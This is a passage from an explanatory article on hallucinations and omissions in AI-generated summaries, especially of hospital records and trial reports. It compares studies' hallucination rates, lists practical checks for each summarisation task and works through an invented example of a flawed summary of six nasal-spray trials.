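A patient's record can contain hundreds of notes by different doctors and nurses, so summarising it is a multi-document task. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a summary tool built into hospital record software, across a system of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results of their August preprint. Across 706 summaries, the tool used an average of only 5.8% of the patient's available notes.

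The researchers built an automatic detector that splits a summary into small facts and flags hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five others, where it agreed with doctors on 96.95% of 295 facts. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts, or about seven per summary.

The detector agreed with the doctors 97% of the time, but it flags only about 12% of facts, so the remaining 3% could change the estimate considerably. If all the disagreements were false alarms, and the same proportion held in the other summaries, the true rate would be closer to 9%. Yesil Science calls the flagged facts fabricated, but some could be distortions, or inferences that another doctor would accept.

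The 5.8% figure is also hard to interpret. Notes repeat each other, so a tool that picked the right ones could ignore most of a record and lose little. But the reader cannot tell from the summary whether it picked the right ones. If the summary mentions no penicillin allergy, one may still be recorded in a note the tool never used.

The tool was also inconsistent. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Almost all the clinicians they surveyed found the tool easy to use, but fewer than half felt comfortable relying on it with little verification.

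*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested ten models on artificial patient records and found a hallucination rate close to zero for every model. Yet even with the best prompting method, the models left out 45% to 62% of the clinically relevant findings when they summarised a whole patient. Omission may therefore be a larger risk than hallucination when models summarise patient records.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

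The three headline figures do not show that chatbots are less reliable in a newsroom than a search engine or a hospital tool.

| Study | What the rate counts | Who judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagar and colleagues | Whole responses with at least one hallucination | One researcher | 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | Small claims without support in the cited pages | A language model | 11.0% |
| Bodanki and colleagues | Small facts flagged as hallucinations | An automatic detector | 11.8% |

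If we count whole overviews instead of individual claims, 58% of Google's overviews contain at least one unsupported claim. That is nearly twice the newsroom figure, but the comparison still isn't fair, because the questions differed and a program that tests every claim may flag details that a human reader would let pass.

Results for single documents have the same problem. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) examines clinical notes written from transcripts of 100 medical consultations, one transcript per note. A judge model found a hallucination rate of 35.2% when its instructions required literal support, and 9.1% when they allowed reasonable medical inference. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. The notes were the same each time, so changing the definition of hallucination was enough to move the rate by 26 percentage points.

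The human figure of 10.4% is a useful baseline because it is close to the 11% for search summaries and the 12% for patient records. This comparison gives no evidence that drawing on many documents raises the error rate, though the match could easily be a coincidence. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* provides another baseline from the five models released by spring 2026. By its automatic checks, 21% to 27% of their claims about single sources lacked support.

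Other single-document figures are far lower or far higher. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians label 12,999 sentences from generated notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits. The systems could still be equally reliable, because the first figure is a share of sentences and the second is a share of summaries. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a 37-sentence summary would have a 42% chance of containing at least one.

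*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviews 21 sources but gives no combined hallucination rate, partly because the sources define hallucination differently.

### What to check for each task

The kinds of error are more useful to a reader than the error rates, because the kind of error depends on the model's task. A summary may involve several of the tasks below, sometimes in neighbouring sentences.

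| Task | Likely error | Cheapest useful check | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating one document | A wrong detail, a lost qualification or an opinion presented as fact | Read the source passage behind each important claim | Strong |
| Merging reports that agree | Details from different times or events joined together | Compare the main facts with the most recent report | Moderate |
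| Picking out shared points | A point from one document presented as common to several | Find the point in a second document | Moderate, mostly from older models |
| Stating the balance of evidence | Too much certainty, or one study counted twice | List each study's result once and compare the list with the conclusion | Strong that errors are common |
| Asking about something the documents may not contain | An answer with no basis in the documents | Search the documents for the topic and its synonyms | Strong for questions, weaker for summaries |

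Current models restate a single document well enough that a reader can check only the claims that matter. The evidence includes human ratings of recent models on four different kinds of source. Links from the summary to its source make checking much quicker. In a Stanford pilot reported by epocrates, a tool called MedAgentBrief linked each statement in a hospital summary to its source note.

Links are of little use to readers who don't open them, and fluent writing can discourage people from checking at all. NYU Langone Health tried a summary tool on 100 hospital admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors then found more errors in the AI-written summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

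**Merging reports that agree.** Recent models were about as faithful to sets of news articles as to single sources. The main risk is that the reports only seem to agree, because one is out of date or describes a different event. The best report to start with is the most recent, since it is the most likely to contain a correction. The evidence is only moderate because almost all of it comes from news.

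Comparing the reports will not reveal a mistake that every newspaper copied from the same agency.

To check that documents share a point, the reader has to find it in at least two of them, so it helps to ask the model to name two documents for every point. Newer commercial models may make fewer errors in picking out shared points than the ones Belem and colleagues tested, but nobody has repeated the test with them.

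Stating the balance of evidence is the task that most needs a human check. Models from 2023 to September 2026 had trouble with it, and links to individual studies do not solve the problem. If a good systematic review exists, reading its conclusion takes less work than checking the trials.

Without a review, the reader needs a short table of the results. A model can prepare the table, and the reader can check each row against one report. A program or spreadsheet can average the results.

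Many 2026 models answered questions about things that appear nowhere in their input, so a confident answer is not evidence that the documents cover the topic. A reader can check in seconds by searching the documents for it. The search can miss an unusual synonym, but a reader who finds nothing can ask the model for an exact quotation and search for that. The direct evidence for summaries comes from Belem and colleagues' tests of 2024 models.

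The reverse mistake is to assume that something isn't in the record because the summary doesn't mention it, as with the missing allergy. None of the checks in the table would reliably reveal an omission. A doctor could instead list what the summary must contain, such as allergies, current medicines and recent operations, and look in the record for anything the summary lacks. The same list works for most patients, so it takes little effort after the first time.

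### A summary of six trial reports

Suppose a doctor asks a model to summarise six invented reports about a nasal spray against flu. Each describes a trial that compared the spray with a placebo in about 600 adults, and each estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

| Report | Reduction in flu infections (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Mentions nosebleeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
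| 1 | 2 | −3.9 to 7.9 | Yes |
| 2 | 7 | 1.1 to 12.9 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | −4.9 to 6.9 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | −3.9 to 7.9 | No |
| 5 | 0 | −5.9 to 5.9 | No |
| 6 | 7 | 1.1 to 12.9 | Yes |

The model's summary has five sentences, one for each task:

1. In report 2, the spray cut flu infections by 7%.
2. All the trials compared the spray with a placebo.
3. Four trials recorded nosebleeds.
4. Overall, the evidence shows that the spray prevents flu.
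5. The spray is safe during pregnancy.

The doctor first compares the trial registration numbers, which takes a minute. Reports 2 and 6 have the same number, so they are two papers about one trial, and there are only five trials.

The "7% reduction" is an error. In report 2, 20% of the placebo group and 13% of the spray group caught flu, a difference of 7 percentage points but a 35% reduction in infections. Searching the report for the number 7 would not expose the error, because the number appears there, so the doctor has to read the passage.

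**The placebo.** A search finds a placebo group in the methods of every report. The sentence is correct.

The doctor searches for "nosebleed" and the medical term "epistaxis", and finds them in reports 1, 2, 3 and 6. These four reports cover only three trials. Checking any one of them alone would have seemed to confirm the sentence.

**The overall conclusion.** The standard errors are equal, so the pooled result is a simple average. Counting all six reports gives a reduction of 3.2 points, with an interval of 0.8 to 5.6, which appears to show a benefit. Counting each trial once gives

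**(2 + 7 + 1 + 2 + 0) ÷ 5 = 2.4 points**

with an interval of −0.2 to 5.0. The spray may reduce infections, but the trials are also compatible with no effect. The doctor should replace the model's sentence with one that gives this estimate and its uncertainty. "The spray does not work" would be just as wrong.

A search for "pregnan", which matches both "pregnant" and "pregnancy", finds only lists of people the trials excluded. The reports contain no evidence about safety in pregnancy, so the doctor deletes the sentence.

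Only the sentence about the placebo remains unchanged. Four of the five checks needed only a search or a look at one passage, and calculating the average takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. If the doctor has time for only one check, comparing the registration numbers is a good choice, because both the nosebleed count and the overall conclusion depend on it.
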